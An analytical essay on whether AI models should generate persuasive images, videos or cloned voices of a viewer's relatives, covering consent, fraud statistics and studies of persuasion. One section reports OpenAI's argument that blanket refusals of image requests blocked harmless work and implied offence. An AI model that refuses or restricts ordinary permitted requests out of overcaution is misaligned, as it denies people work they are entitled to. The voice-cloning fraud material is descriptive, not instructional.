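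No regulator appears to have acted over the tagging feature. The nearest legal challenge is a proposed class action against Meta, filed in a federal court in Illinois on 4 September 2026. Two parents and their children brought it, according to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026). In a press release, their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), allege that Meta used Facebook and Instagram pictures without proper notice or consent to train image models, including Muse Image, and to develop facial recognition for smart glasses.

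The suit is mainly about training and face data, but the plaintiffs also contend that Meta can extract and store face data from pictures that users submit in prompts. Their proposed class includes people whose images reached Meta's models that way, so it could include a woman whose husband had uploaded her photograph, even if she had never used the model herself.

### From a picture to an advertisement

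Agreeing to appear in a picture is not the same as agreeing to appear in an advertisement. A man lets his sister use his face because she is his sister and he has some idea what she will do with it. A shop that uses the picture to advertise a coat to their mother gains from her trust in him, and she may reasonably think he recommends the coat. He might have refused that use or asked for money.

Several critics of Meta drew a similar distinction between uses. CAA wanted performers to be able to set their own terms and prevent "unauthorized endorsements". In an August letter, Public Citizen (2026) argued that sharing photos with friends does not give companies blanket permission to use them as commercial training data. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly when a brother shares photos with his family and his likeness is then used, without his permission, to sell them coats.

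This distinction is hard to build into a model because the same image can serve both purposes. Meta invites people to download what they make with Muse Image and share it anywhere, so a picture made for fun in July could be in a shop's campaign by November. The model could not have detected that later use when it generated the picture. The deployer is better placed to check, since an advertising platform always knows when somebody is paying to show an image. The platform could refuse to run an ad showing a recognisable private person unless that person had approved the specific ad.

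In its announcement, Meta also promised to bring Muse Image to advertisers through Advantage+ creative, its set of automated advertising tools. By the end of March 2026, over 8 million advertisers used one or more of the company's AI tools for making ads, according to PPC Land. Nothing in the announcement suggests that advertisers would be able to use pictures of a viewer's relatives. But PPC Land found it unclear whether the model would be on by default for advertisers. It noted that a few weeks earlier, Meta had enrolled the outdoor retailer REI in a different image-editing tool without the retailer's knowledge, and an ad with a visibly deformed bicycle ran for about a week before anyone at REI noticed. A family is even less likely than a retailer's marketing department to notice a changed setting.

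### Asking the viewer as well

Even if a daughter fully consents to appear in a clip, her father's complaint about it still stands. If an insurer has paid her for the use of her face, he is the one whose evening will be interrupted by her telling him to buy a policy. Her agreement could even make the ad more effective, because the insurer could truthfully add that she had approved it.

OpenAI and Meta designed their permissions for the person depicted. Neither described a setting that would let people decline videos of their own relatives. Sora users could block an account from messaging them, but a father who blocked his wife to avoid one kind of video would also have lost her other messages in the app.

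A supporter of the consent view can reply that a service should require the viewer's agreement as well. One objection is that people don't normally need permission to persuade someone. A wife doesn't ask her husband whether she may bring up his drinking, and advertisers don't ask passers-by before showing them a billboard. But an insurer that wants to show a man his daughter has to find out who she is, which means that it or the platform must use information about his family. People already object to less striking uses of their private lives in advertising. In October 2025, 36 organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate and suspend Meta's plan to personalise ads using people's conversations with its chatbots (EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025)).

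A workable version might begin with a setting in the father's account, off by default, where he names the relatives who may appear, the subjects they may raise and who may request the clips. His daughter would then receive a request naming him as the viewer and showing her the sponsor and the script. She would watch the finished clip before he did. When he watched it, a notice would tell him who had requested it and that she had approved the script. Either of them could stop it with a button beside the clip, and the service would tell the other only that it was no longer available, which might prevent a quarrel. Both permissions would lapse after a few months unless renewed.

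The smoker's case would be simple under this rule. He is both requester and viewer, so only his daughter would have to be asked. The insurer's case would be much harder, because the father would have to sign up in advance for advertisements featuring his own child. Few people might do that, in which case the rule would mostly block advertisements that viewers did not want.

If the viewer had to agree beforehand, a wife could not show her husband a generated clip of their son pleading with him to stop drinking unless he consented. People who most need to hear an appeal are often the least willing to agree to it in advance. She could still ask their son to speak to him.

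The viewer's agreement also has to meet the same conditions as the relative's. A father may understand in January what he is agreeing to and still be unprepared for the clip that arrives in March, on the evening after his daughter moves out. Klenk's objection would still apply, since the insurer may care no more about the father's reasons for buying a policy than it did before he agreed. But his grievance would be weaker because he chose to expose himself to the appeal, much as someone who buys a ticket for a sad film chooses to be upset. His wife would also see their daughter selling insurance on a shared television, so a careful deployer would keep such clips to personal devices.

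Neither agreement would stop a fraudster, who will look for a service that asks nobody.

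## The case for allowing it and punishing harmful use

A consent rule mostly burdens honest people, because fraudsters can avoid it. Supporters of the harm view therefore want companies and courts to act against fraud, harassment and deceptive advertising, which are already unlawful, and to leave other requests alone. They believe most people who ask for pictures of their family have affectionate or useful reasons, and that nobody should need permission to express themselves.

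Supporters of this approach are probably right that most requests are harmless, but no AI company appears to have published figures on what people ask for when they upload a relative's photograph. Even if 99 requests in 100 were harmless, the remaining one could do more damage than the others did good.

### Expression without permission

American civil-liberties groups have made the free-expression argument against the NO FAKES bill, which would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. In *NO FAKES Act* (2025), a short briefing, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) concedes that deceptive replicas can do harm, for example by making the public think someone has endorsed a product. But it argues that the US Constitution protects many other uses, such as news, commentary and art, and that existing law already deals with many of the harms. It would accept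 narrow changes to fill any gaps.

In July 2025, groups including the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and the American Civil Liberties Union wrote to a congressional committee, urging it to examine how current law protects "performers and regular people alike" before pursuing anything new. EFF reported similar demands from a coalition that included the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argues that creativity cannot thrive if people constantly need permission, and that the government can already punish AI-generated expression that amounts to fraud or defamation.

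Permission can be especially hard to get within a family. Suppose a woman generates a short film about growing up with a father who drank, hoping to persuade her brother to get help for his own drinking. Under a strict consent rule, she would need her father's agreement, and he has a strong reason to refuse. People have long written memoirs about relatives who would have preferred silence. Under Kirkpatrick's distinction between depiction and simulation, she could draw her father but not generate his face from photographs. A supporter of the harm view would ask why her choice of tool should decide whether she may tell her own story.

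However, the civil-liberties argument doesn't cover everything the harm view would allow. These groups oppose a law, and a company that declines to make a video is exercising its own freedom to choose what it produces. FIRE also accepts that the right of publicity has traditionally applied to overtly commercial uses such as advertising, and calls that limit a "guardrail" that the bill would break. The woman with the film can rely on this reasoning, but an insurer that advertises with a daughter's face without asking her can't.

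### OpenAI's move away from blanket refusals

OpenAI adopted some of the same reasoning in March 2025, when it added GPT-4o image generation to ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, published that week, the company's head of model behaviour wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm.

The essay mainly argues that companies notice the harm they might cause by allowing something but rarely count the good they prevent by refusing. It also argues that AI lab employees should not decide what other people may create, and that people should not have to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases. Refusals can also insult people. Without clear guidelines, OpenAI's model had refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that these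 features were offensive.

The author does not measure these benefits and accepts some exceptions even in principle. OpenAI chose stronger protections for under-18s and let public figures opt out of being depicted. An opt-out list is little use to an ordinary grandmother. A model may be able to draw a famous actor from a name alone, but it needs an uploaded picture to draw the grandmother, so OpenAI would have to compare uploaded faces with hers to honour her objection.

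OpenAI's written rules are stricter than the essay might suggest. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) barred users from editing images of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The company also prohibits fraud, impersonation, manipulation, political campaigning and exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

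None of these clauses deals specifically with relatives. On a natural reading of the November policy, a user may depict his grandmother as a clay figure without asking her, because nobody would mistake the result for a recording. A realistic clip of a daughter recommending an insurer to her father needs her consent if he might think it is real. A campaign may not show a woman her son asking for her vote, even if he has agreed. The smoker's clip of his daughter seems acceptable while he keeps it to himself, since he knows it is artificial. A strict reader might still say that using her tears exploits his vulnerability. In effect, OpenAI combines the harm view with a consent rule for likenesses that could pass as real.

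### What supporters want to keep

The most attractive example is an appeal that a relative wants to make but can't make alone. Suppose a seven-year-old boy wants his grandfather to stop smoking, but the boy speaks only English and his grandfather only Punjabi. A model could produce a video of the boy asking him to stop in Punjabi, in something close to the boy's own voice. The boy has chosen what to ask, and his parents can check the translation.

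Road safety is another possible use. A father who checks his phone while driving could watch a short clip of his daughter in the passenger seat telling him to put it away. A charity that runs driving courses could offer each parent a version with their own child instead of an actor. A clip that showed the child injured would be much harder to defend, even if it worked better.

Families can also use generated images and video to help an older relative remember. A granddaughter might make a short film of her grandmother's wedding from three surviving photographs to start a conversation. The film would not be persuasive content, but a video of the grandmother's late husband asking her to eat her lunch would be. If she has dementia, either one might make her believe in a scene that never happened.

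Direct evidence that these uses help is missing. No trial appears to have compared a generated relative with a real recording, an actor or a leaflet and measured whether people quit smoking, put their phones away or remembered more. Families can also get much of the benefit by filming the relative on a phone, if the relative is willing and nearby. When a model refuses, a family therefore loses the generated clip's advantage over the best substitute, which may be large for the boy who can't speak Punjabi and small for a daughter who lives upstairs.

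### Fraud in a relative's voice

Fraud is the hardest problem for supporters of the harm view, because a fraudster can use the same technology that would let the boy speak to his grandfather. The fraudster contacts a grandmother, pretends to be her grandson or to be holding him captive, and demands money before she has time to think.

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which the fraudster imitates a loved one in trouble. That was a tiny part of the nearly $21 billion in losses reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $3.5 billion in losses to imposters of every kind in 2025 (FTC, 2026). Its announcement gave separate figures for people posing as businesses (nearly $1 billion)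 and government agencies (about $920 million), but none for people posing as relatives. Older people may be at greater risk. In data for 2023, the FTC found that adults 60 and over were 53% more likely than younger adults to report losing money to someone impersonating a friend or family member.

It is unknown how many of these frauds involve AI. The FBI counts distress scams together with romance scams, and its chapter on AI gives no separate share for distress scams. Of the 23,159 complaints in the combined category, 626 (2.7%) mentioned AI. That share may be too low, because victims who never suspected a cloned voice would not mention one. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. The share may also be too high, because a stranger sobbing on a bad line can sound like a grandson without any software, and a victim who has read about voice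 cloning may wrongly blame it.

Criminals imitate relatives in pictures too. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (5 December 2025) warned that criminals were altering photos from social media and sending them as proof that they had kidnapped someone. The pictures often contained mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo. The FBI advised families to agree on a code word and always to try to reach the relative before considering payment. The warning gave no number of cases and did not mention AI, so it is evidence that this fraud exists but not that image models have made it common.

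There is better evidence on how convincing a cloned voice can be. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 people from short recordings with the commercial service ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the median listener made that judgement for only 11% of pairs. The difference roughly indicates how much cloning adds to an old fraud, because a fraudster without a clone has to rely on sounding similar.

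Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to judge whether single clips were real or AI-generated. The listeners knew that some voices were artificial, but they correctly identified the clones only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 80% figure is not an estimate of how often a clone would fool a family. The listeners were hearing strangers, mostly in clips of a few seconds, and nobody was asking them for money. A mother knows her son's voice far better than a stranger's and might notice something wrong with a clone, but she might also be less careful if the voice was crying and said he was in hospital.

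### Whether fraudsters would go elsewhere

Supporters of the harm view reply that restrictions on mainstream tools would not stop such frauds. Fraudsters can download models and run them without any company's checks, so a refusal might deprive the boy of his video and delay the fraudster only briefly. It could even make the fraudster harder to catch, because a commercial service can keep payment and upload records for the police, while no company would have such records if the fraudster ran a model on a private computer.

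This is probably right about organised gangs, which can spread the effort of setting up unrestricted software over thousands of calls, but it is less convincing about everyone else. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in New Hampshire's primaries. Barrington and colleagues recount that a political consultant was behind the calls and that a magician made the audio for $150. He used ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. A refusal by ElevenLabs might not have stopped them, since they could have hired an impressionist. But the case shows that some people with the means to look for an unrestricted tool use a convenient one instead.

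Many people who would misuse a relative's likeness may be even less determined. A nephew who wants his aunt's savings, or a violent husband trying to bring his wife home, has a single target and may not know how to install a model. If the app on his phone refused, he could still send a message, but he might never make a video.

How much a restriction helps depends on how many wrongdoers start with a mainstream tool and how many of them give up when it refuses. If 40 in every 100 started there and a quarter of those gave up, the restriction would prevent 10 frauds in 100. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured the real ones, for instance by comparing reports of family scams before and after a large service tightened its rules. Preventing 10 frauds in 100 would easily justify a check that took honest users a minute, but it might not justify removing the feature.

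Refusing to show relatives persuading viewers would also be a poor way to stop fake distress calls. A fraudster can enter "I've had an accident" without mentioning a grandmother, and a voice service cannot tell who will hear the result. A more effective check would require the voice's owner to record a new sentence before the service clones the voice. The fraudster would struggle to pass that check whatever story he told, while the boy could pass it in a few seconds. The check is a form of verified consent, so supporters of the harm view may need to borrow from the consent view to deal with fraud. The requirement would also stop the grandmother's family from cloning her late husband's voice, because he can't record a sentence.

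### Why punishment often comes too late

Courts and regulators can punish only what they find out about. The FTC (2025) cites an analysis of its consumer surveys in which 4.8% of fraud victims said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Most of the frauds in those surveys involved small sums. Another study matched the records of victims in nine FTC cases with complaints about the same companies. The reporting rate was 2.0% in cases with average losses below $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with higher average losses.

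At a complaint rate of 4.8%, punishment would be a weak deterrent even if every complaint led to a penalty. A fraudster would be penalized about once in every 21 attempts, so a fine would have to exceed roughly 21 times the gain from each fraud to make the crime unprofitable. Many complaints don't lead to a penalty, so in practice the fine would have to be even larger.

Punishment works better against people who deceive many victims. If each victim had an independent 4.8% chance of complaining, someone who defrauded 50 families would face a 91% chance of at least one complaint. The Biden call reached too many voters to stay secret, and the authorities fined the consultant $6 million and the telecommunications company that transmitted the calls $1 million. An insurer that showed a million fathers unauthorised videos of their daughters would also soon receive complaints, and the authorities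 could find it and collect a fine. The threat of a penalty is therefore much more useful against advertisers and platforms than against someone who deceives a single relative.

Victims also have to discover the fraud quickly to get their money back, because a freeze can help only before the money moves on. In 2024, the FBI and its partner banks froze $469 million of the $651.5 million lost in 2,651 cases, according to the FTC.

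Viewers may never discover that a persuasive video was generated. If a father mistakes one for a real message from his daughter and buys the policy she recommends, he gets a genuine policy and has no reason to complain. He might learn the truth only if he mentioned the video to her. She can't complain either, because he watched it on his own phone and she has never heard of it.

Courts may be unable to punish other harms. Suppose the wife whose husband drinks shows him a clip of their adult son pleading with him to stop, and the husband later learns that the son never said it. The husband feels humiliated and the son is furious with his mother. But nobody has lost money, one video is hardly harassment, and the clip may accurately represent what the son thinks. Neither man is likely to want to sue her. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer group that has joined EFF in opposing the NO FAKES bill,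 separates the commercial, dignitary and democratic harms of digital replicas and doubts that a single solution could address all three. The son's complaint concerns his dignity, but laws against fraud and deceptive advertising mainly protect people from being misled.

A supporter of the harm view can reasonably answer that the law should stay out of most family quarrels. That is a good reason not to punish the wife, but it doesn't show that a company should make the clip without first asking her whether her son has agreed.

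## Whether a relative's likeness persuades more than a stranger's

No published experiment appears to have compared an appeal from a generated version of a viewer's own relative with the same appeal from a generated stranger. This gap matters most to the view that models should refuse to make such content. If a father is no more likely to buy insurance when his daughter's likeness promotes it than when an actor's does, the worry about exploiting his attachment to her is much weaker.

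The available evidence is indirect. Researchers have tested people's own faces and voices, faces blended too subtly to notice, friends' names in advertisements, and doctored family photographs. These differ from a generated likeness of a relative in ways that could change the result.

### Calls in a relative's voice

In the study closest to the missing experiment, *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025) recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. They cloned one person's voice in each pair and used it in a staged scam call to the other that appeared to come from a number the recipient trusted. From the participants' accounts, they concluded that a familiar voice on a trusted number was highly persuasive. The participants expected such calls to work best in family emergencies.

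This is some evidence that a clone can fool people who know the speaker well. It is weak evidence of how much the relationship adds, because only seven people received calls, apparently none in a stranger's voice, and a trusted number makes any caller more believable. The calls were also meant to pass as real, so the results may not apply to a father who knows that a model made his daughter's plea.

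A much larger study appears to show that relatives have a strong effect. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* had 4,100 American adults each judge one recording or transcript of a scam. The most successful scam used a cloned voice to play a sister in distress. About 36% of listeners said they would or might comply, compared with 16.5% across all the scams, and the odds of complying were more than five times those for a fake call from Mastercard.

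But the scripts differed as well as the voices, and nothing suggests that the researchers cloned the voices of participants' own sisters. A human stranger's request for a donation reached 32.6%. Much of the sister's advantage over Mastercard may therefore come from her story, which a good actor could also tell.

A close relationship may even make an imitation less convincing. Zhang, Xian and Schuab, in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, interviewed seven people about deepfake scams they had experienced. The victims more readily believed impersonations of people they knew moderately well, perhaps because they knew enough to recognise the person but not enough to notice mistakes. Seven people's memories can't establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that persuasion rises steadily with closeness.

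### Seeing oneself in an advertisement

There is more research on advertisements that show the viewer. *Self-endorsing versus other-endorsing in virtual environments* (Ahn and Bailenson, 2011) reports three experiments comparing the viewer with an unfamiliar person as the face of a brand. In online advertisements, people who saw themselves liked the brand more and were more inclined to buy it, and photographs worked better than text. In virtual reality, participants preferred the clothing brand their virtual self wore to the one other people wore. In the last experiment, the interactivity of the virtual self also contributed to the effect.

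Ahn and Bailenson found evidence that "self-referencing" explains part of this. Viewers connect the advertisement with what they already know about themselves, which makes the brand seem more relevant. A mother might do something similar with a picture of her son, since much of what she knows and cares about involves him, but the experiments did not test that.

The results apply best to something like Glance's shopping screen. Seeing himself in a jacket shows a man roughly how it might look on him, as seeing her son in a winter coat does for a mother. The results apply less well to pleas, because the virtual self in these experiments wears or uses a product and does not plead with anyone.

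*Self-endorsing in Digital Advertisement* reports two small follow-ups. In one, which had 63 participants and used unfamiliar brands, ads with both the viewer's name and picture improved attitudes more than ads with only the picture or with neither. If the researchers split participants evenly among the three versions, each group had 21 people, which is enough to reliably detect only very large differences.

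The other follow-up, with 75 participants, compared advertisements people had made of themselves with ones someone else had made of them. For existing brands, the self-made versions led to more self-referencing, which was associated with a better opinion of the brand. If this carries over to relatives, the smoker who requests a clip of his daughter may find it more persuasive than an identical clip sent by a charity.

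Later marketing researchers have treated the viewer's own face as the extreme case of an approachable endorser. In *#WowItsMe*, Krick, Krause and colleagues (2023) call its use in advertisements "own-face advertising". Their three experiments also concern the viewer's own face, so they do not show how a spouse's or child's face would affect the viewer.

### Faces blended too subtly to notice

A face morph is a blend of two faces, and the viewer often can't tell that one of them is familiar. If people trust faces blended with their own, they might also trust a relative's face, since relatives tend to look alike. An advertiser could also blend a little of a daughter's face into a human model's, and her father might respond without knowing why.

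The best-known positive results come from politics. In *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence* (2008), Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues blended voters' photographs with those of candidates. Voters preferred unfamiliar candidates whose faces had been blended with their own, and did not notice the resemblance. Shortly before the 2004 presidential election, blending voters' faces with those of George W. Bush and John Kerry swayed independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans. When the researchers also varied party and policy, these influenced voters more than facial similarity did.

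Peer, Samat and Acquisti (2018), in *Can Digital Face Morphs Influence Attitudes and Online Behaviors?*, tried to turn such results into a technique advertisers could use. They used photographs that people had made public on Facebook. In their first study, 188 men imagined hiring a private music instructor and chose between two faces, one containing the participant's own face and the other containing another participant's. Only 49% chose the instructor who looked like them.

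Their next study asked 310 women to disclose sensitive information to a therapist, whose picture was a morph made from either the participant's face or someone else's. Both groups made about the same number of admissions. Poor photographs might have hidden an effect, so the researchers then took high-quality pictures of 495 men and women in a laboratory. Trust in the face was 0.11 standard deviations higher for self-morphs, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). Liking was 0.18 standard deviations higher, at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05), but it was one of several ratings, and the overall judgement showed no significant difference.

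Self-morphs may still have an effect despite these null results. With 188 people, the true share choosing the similar instructor could plausibly be from about 42% to 56%. The laboratory study is compatible with a trust effect from slightly negative to nearly 0.3 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.11 standard deviations, a study of that size would detect it less than a quarter of the time. The three studies do make it unlikely that advertisers could reliably get a large effect from a Facebook photo. Peer and colleagues suggest that earlier findings may be very sensitive to how researchers run the experiment, or may not be robust.

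Morphs of other familiar people are closer to the case of a relative. In *A Tiger and a President*, Tanner and Maeng found that subtle traces of a well-known face could change how trustworthy a stranger looked. But the well-known faces belonged to celebrities, whom the participants had never met.

Results for one's own face may not apply to relatives' faces. Peer and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Bressan and Zucchi in which identical twins behaved more generously towards a face blended with their own than towards one blended with their twin's. This suggests that the effect isn't simply a response to family resemblance.

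Morphs work, if they work, because viewers don't recognise the face. A father who sees his daughter on a screen knows who she is, and his response depends on his feelings and beliefs about her. The morph studies are therefore more relevant to covert advertising than to the pleas that the refusal view is mainly about.

### Voices the listener knows

Voice experiments come closer to measuring behaviour. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray found that people trusted an automated partner significantly more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice. According to Zamir's review on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, participants could keep $1.25 or give it to the partner. The partner could then keep the money or roll a die that gave the participant a five-in-six chance of receiving $3.50. Before deciding, participants heard a message from the partner encouraging them to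 take part.

In an earlier conference paper on this work, *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (2022), the automated partner always rolled the die. Trusting it was worth about $2.92 on average, so the people the clone persuaded made a good decision. But they learned nothing from the voice about what the partner would do, and it would presumably have been just as persuasive if the partner had planned to keep the money. Supporters of the refusal view object to this kind of influence.

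The conference version compared cloned voices with a default male computer voice. A clone of a woman's voice therefore differed from the default in sex as well as familiarity, which makes it harder to tell which difference caused the extra trust.

Research also suggests that a familiar-sounding voice is more persuasive. In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun describes comparing the voices of entrepreneurs and investors on the American television programme Shark Tank. She and her colleagues found that people are more easily persuaded by voices similar to their own. Hyun adds that similarity matters most when listeners have little other information. A father listening to his daughter has years of experience to draw on, including whether she usually gives good advice, so similarity may matter less to him.

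Only one of these lines of research has used the voice of someone the listener knew in person. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) asked 17 students to rate their lecturer from memory and then to rate an animated character. The character spoke once in a clone of the lecturer's voice and once in an unfamiliar cloned voice, to test whether the familiar voice would transfer the lecturer's personality to the character. With the lecturer's voice, the character's ratings moved closer to the lecturer's for likability and agreeableness, but not for competence or the other traits.

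Kuch and colleagues repeated the test online with 65 people who followed one of two social media creators. The effects on likability and agreeableness did not recur, and there was no significant effect on trust. Only extraversion changed in the expected direction. The researchers tested eight outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If the voice affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be roughly one in three.

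Participants often recognised the voice but complained that the character's face was stiff or that the voice didn't suit it. A generated clip of a viewer's daughter would have both her face and her voice, so it might avoid this mismatch. Kuch and colleagues also measured whether listeners judged two people alike, not whether they would do what the character asked. They note that the effects may differ for relatives and close friends.

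### Friends who really liked the product

The largest experiments tested the names of real friends. In the early 2010s, Facebook could add a line to an advertisement saying that a friend of the viewer liked the advertiser's page. Bakshy, Eckles and colleagues (2012), in *Social Influence in Social Advertising*, randomly varied these cues in two very large field experiments. Even a friend's name in small grey text increased the response, and the increase was greatest for the friends the viewer communicated with most. These results are the best field evidence that closeness makes an endorsement more persuasive.

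How much a friend's endorsement helps an advertisement depends on the product. *Social Advertising Effectiveness Across Products* (Huang, Aral and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with more than 37 million users of the Chinese app WeChat and advertisements for 71 products. Showing a friend's endorsement helped much more with food, clothing and cars than with financial services or electrical appliances. On this evidence, a daughter's likeness might be more effective in selling her father a coat than in selling him life insurance.

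In *Social Advertising* (2012), Catherine Tucker tested a charity's advertisements on Facebook and found that advertising to the friends of existing supporters worked, mainly because friends tend to have similar interests. The advertisements worked less well when their text openly appealed to friends' influence. The same may be true of a clip in which a daughter tells her father to buy something, since it very openly uses her influence.

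These cues were also true. If a friend had liked a restaurant's page, the viewer learned something about the restaurant from a person whose taste they knew. A generated daughter who recommends an insurer gives her father no such information, because whoever requested the clip chose her words and she may never have heard of the company. If he understands this, he has good reason to ignore her recommendation, and much of the effect that Bakshy and colleagues measured could vanish. Otherwise, the clip deceives him into treating the recommendation as his daughter's own.

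Even a daughter who agrees to let an insurer use her face may have no opinion about its policies. The clip would be comparable to the Facebook cue only if she held the view she appears to express.

### When personalisation goes too far

Several studies suggest that personalisation helps up to a point and then puts people off. According to the Advertising Research Foundation, an American industry body, one study of generated faces found that moderate resemblance to the viewer improved advertising but that too much could backfire (its summary doesn't give the size of either effect). *The Inverted U-Shaped Effect of Personalization on Consumer Attitudes* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three experiments on generated advertisements for travel, sports drinks and smart speakers. Moderate personalisation did best, while high levels made people feel threatened and less trusting.

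This scale measures either how closely the person shown resembles the viewer or how much personal data is used. Neither captures a father's relationship with his daughter, so her likeness doesn't necessarily belong at the far end, where advertising fails. He might find an insurer's use of her face outrageous and a road-safety charity's use of it moving, even if both used the same photograph.

Personalised advertising has a modest effect even without a relative in it. In *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, Zaino describes a field experiment that Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor ran with an Indian online retailer and more than 21,000 consumers. Some consumers received a video in which a generated spokesperson delivered a script tailored to them. These videos had a click-through rate 9.4% higher than personalised image advertisements and 6.5% higher than a generic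 video. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from novelty. To show that family attachment adds anything, a video with a relative's likeness would have to persuade more than a similarly personalised video with a stranger, not just more than a generic advertisement.

Even the modest gain is uncertain. In *Your world, Your ads*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Lazarov (2026) showed 133 people deepfake advertisements matched to their stated preferences. Personalisation did not help an unknown brand, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed an effect of the size Kumar and Kapoor found.

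### What viewers remember afterwards

A generated family scene could also influence someone after they have forgotten where it came from. In *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Wade, Garry and colleagues (2002) edited childhood photographs of 20 adults to show them in a hot-air balloon, a ride their families said they had never taken. Over three interviews, the participants tried to remember the ride, aided by imagination exercises. Half developed a complete or partial false memory of it.

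The interviews helped the photographs produce false memories, since participants spent three sessions trying to recall the scene. A father who scrolls past a generated clip makes no such effort. Pictures may not be especially effective at creating false memories, either. In *Actually, a Picture Is Worth Less Than 45 Words* (2005), Garry and Wade found that a short false story produced more of them than a doctored photograph.

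Newer tools can animate pictures as well as edit them. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people a set of images and later showed them either the same images or altered versions. People who saw generated videos made from edited images reported about twice as many false memories as people who saw the originals again, and were more confident in them. The images did not come from the participants' own family albums.

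Neither experiment tested whether anyone bought or gave anything. They matter because a father could know that a clip of his daughter is artificial when he watches it, but three months later, with no label in front of him, half remember that she asked him to change his pension.

### Whether a label weakens the effect

Studies of labels have produced conflicting results. In the game that Schanke and colleagues ran, telling participants that their partner was automated made no discernible difference to how many trusted it. But their conference paper cites a field experiment in which an automated agent phoned customers of a Chinese lender and offered to renew their loans. Renewals fell by as much as 79.7% when the agent disclosed that it was automated. People may care less about who is speaking when they are risking $1.25 in a game than when they are taking on a debt.

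Participants in neither experiment were told the most relevant fact. As Zamir points out, those in the game learned that their partner was a bot, but not that it was imitating their own voice, and knowing this might have changed their decisions.

Even without a label, it can matter whether viewers suspect that an image is generated. *AI in disguise* draws on more than 16 billion views of online advertisements from over seven thousand advertisers. Advertisements with generated images got more clicks than those with human-made images, but only if the generated images didn't look generated. Viewers took strong colours as a sign of AI and large faces as a sign of human work, although AI produced larger faces. A close-up of a relative might therefore raise less suspicion than a family scene in strong colours, at least among viewers who don't know that the relative never posed for it.

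In Lazarov's experiment, people who had been made more aware of deepfakes found the advertisements less realistic, which made them more conscious that the ads were fake and less willing to buy. This effect depended on visible flaws, so it may shrink as video models improve.

None of this tests the refusal view's most important claim, that a label corrects what a viewer believes without changing what he feels. A bot in a money game and a stranger in a banner advertisement arouse little feeling even without a label. A video of his daughter crying might still move a father after he has read the label, just as an audience can cry at a film. Or the label might make him angry with whoever used her likeness.

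### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly, at least for adult relatives. Suppose they recruit fathers with grown-up daughters. Each daughter gives verified consent, approves a script and lets a model generate a clip in which she asks the viewer to give part of a £10 payment to a hospice. Each father then sees either his own daughter or another participant's daughter, matched for age. Half the fathers in each group first see a label stating that a model generated the clip. The researchers record how much each father gives.

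Every daughter's clip plays to her own father and to someone else's, so the two groups see the same faces, voices and quality of animation. The script must also avoid the word "Dad" and use the viewer's name in both versions, because personalisation alone might raise donations. With these controls, any systematic difference in giving should come from the relationship.

The results would bear on the three views in different ways:

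| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Daughters and strangers raise similar sums | Attachment adds little to this kind of appeal |
| Daughters raise more, but only without a label | The advantage depends on fathers believing that the daughter really asked, so disclosure may be enough |
| Daughters raise more with or without a label | The likeness works even on viewers who know it is artificial, which supports the refusal view's argument about manipulation |
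| Daughters raise less | Viewers resent the use of their family, and advertisers have little to gain |

Another group of fathers could watch a clip of a stranger beside an ordinary photograph of their own daughter. If they gave as much as fathers who watched their daughter speak, the effect would come from being reminded of her, which doesn't require a video.

The unlabelled clips raise an ethical problem because some fathers would think their daughter had recorded the appeal. Researchers could warn everyone beforehand that some videos in the study are generated and explain the details afterwards. The warning would make the unlabelled clips less deceptive than they would be outside the study, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of a label. Researchers should also wait until after the donation to ask fathers whether they think their clip was generated. *LLM-Generated Ads*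 (2025) used this order when comparing human-made and AI-made advertisements, so that the question about AI could not influence people's preferences.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two equal groups, a standard approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

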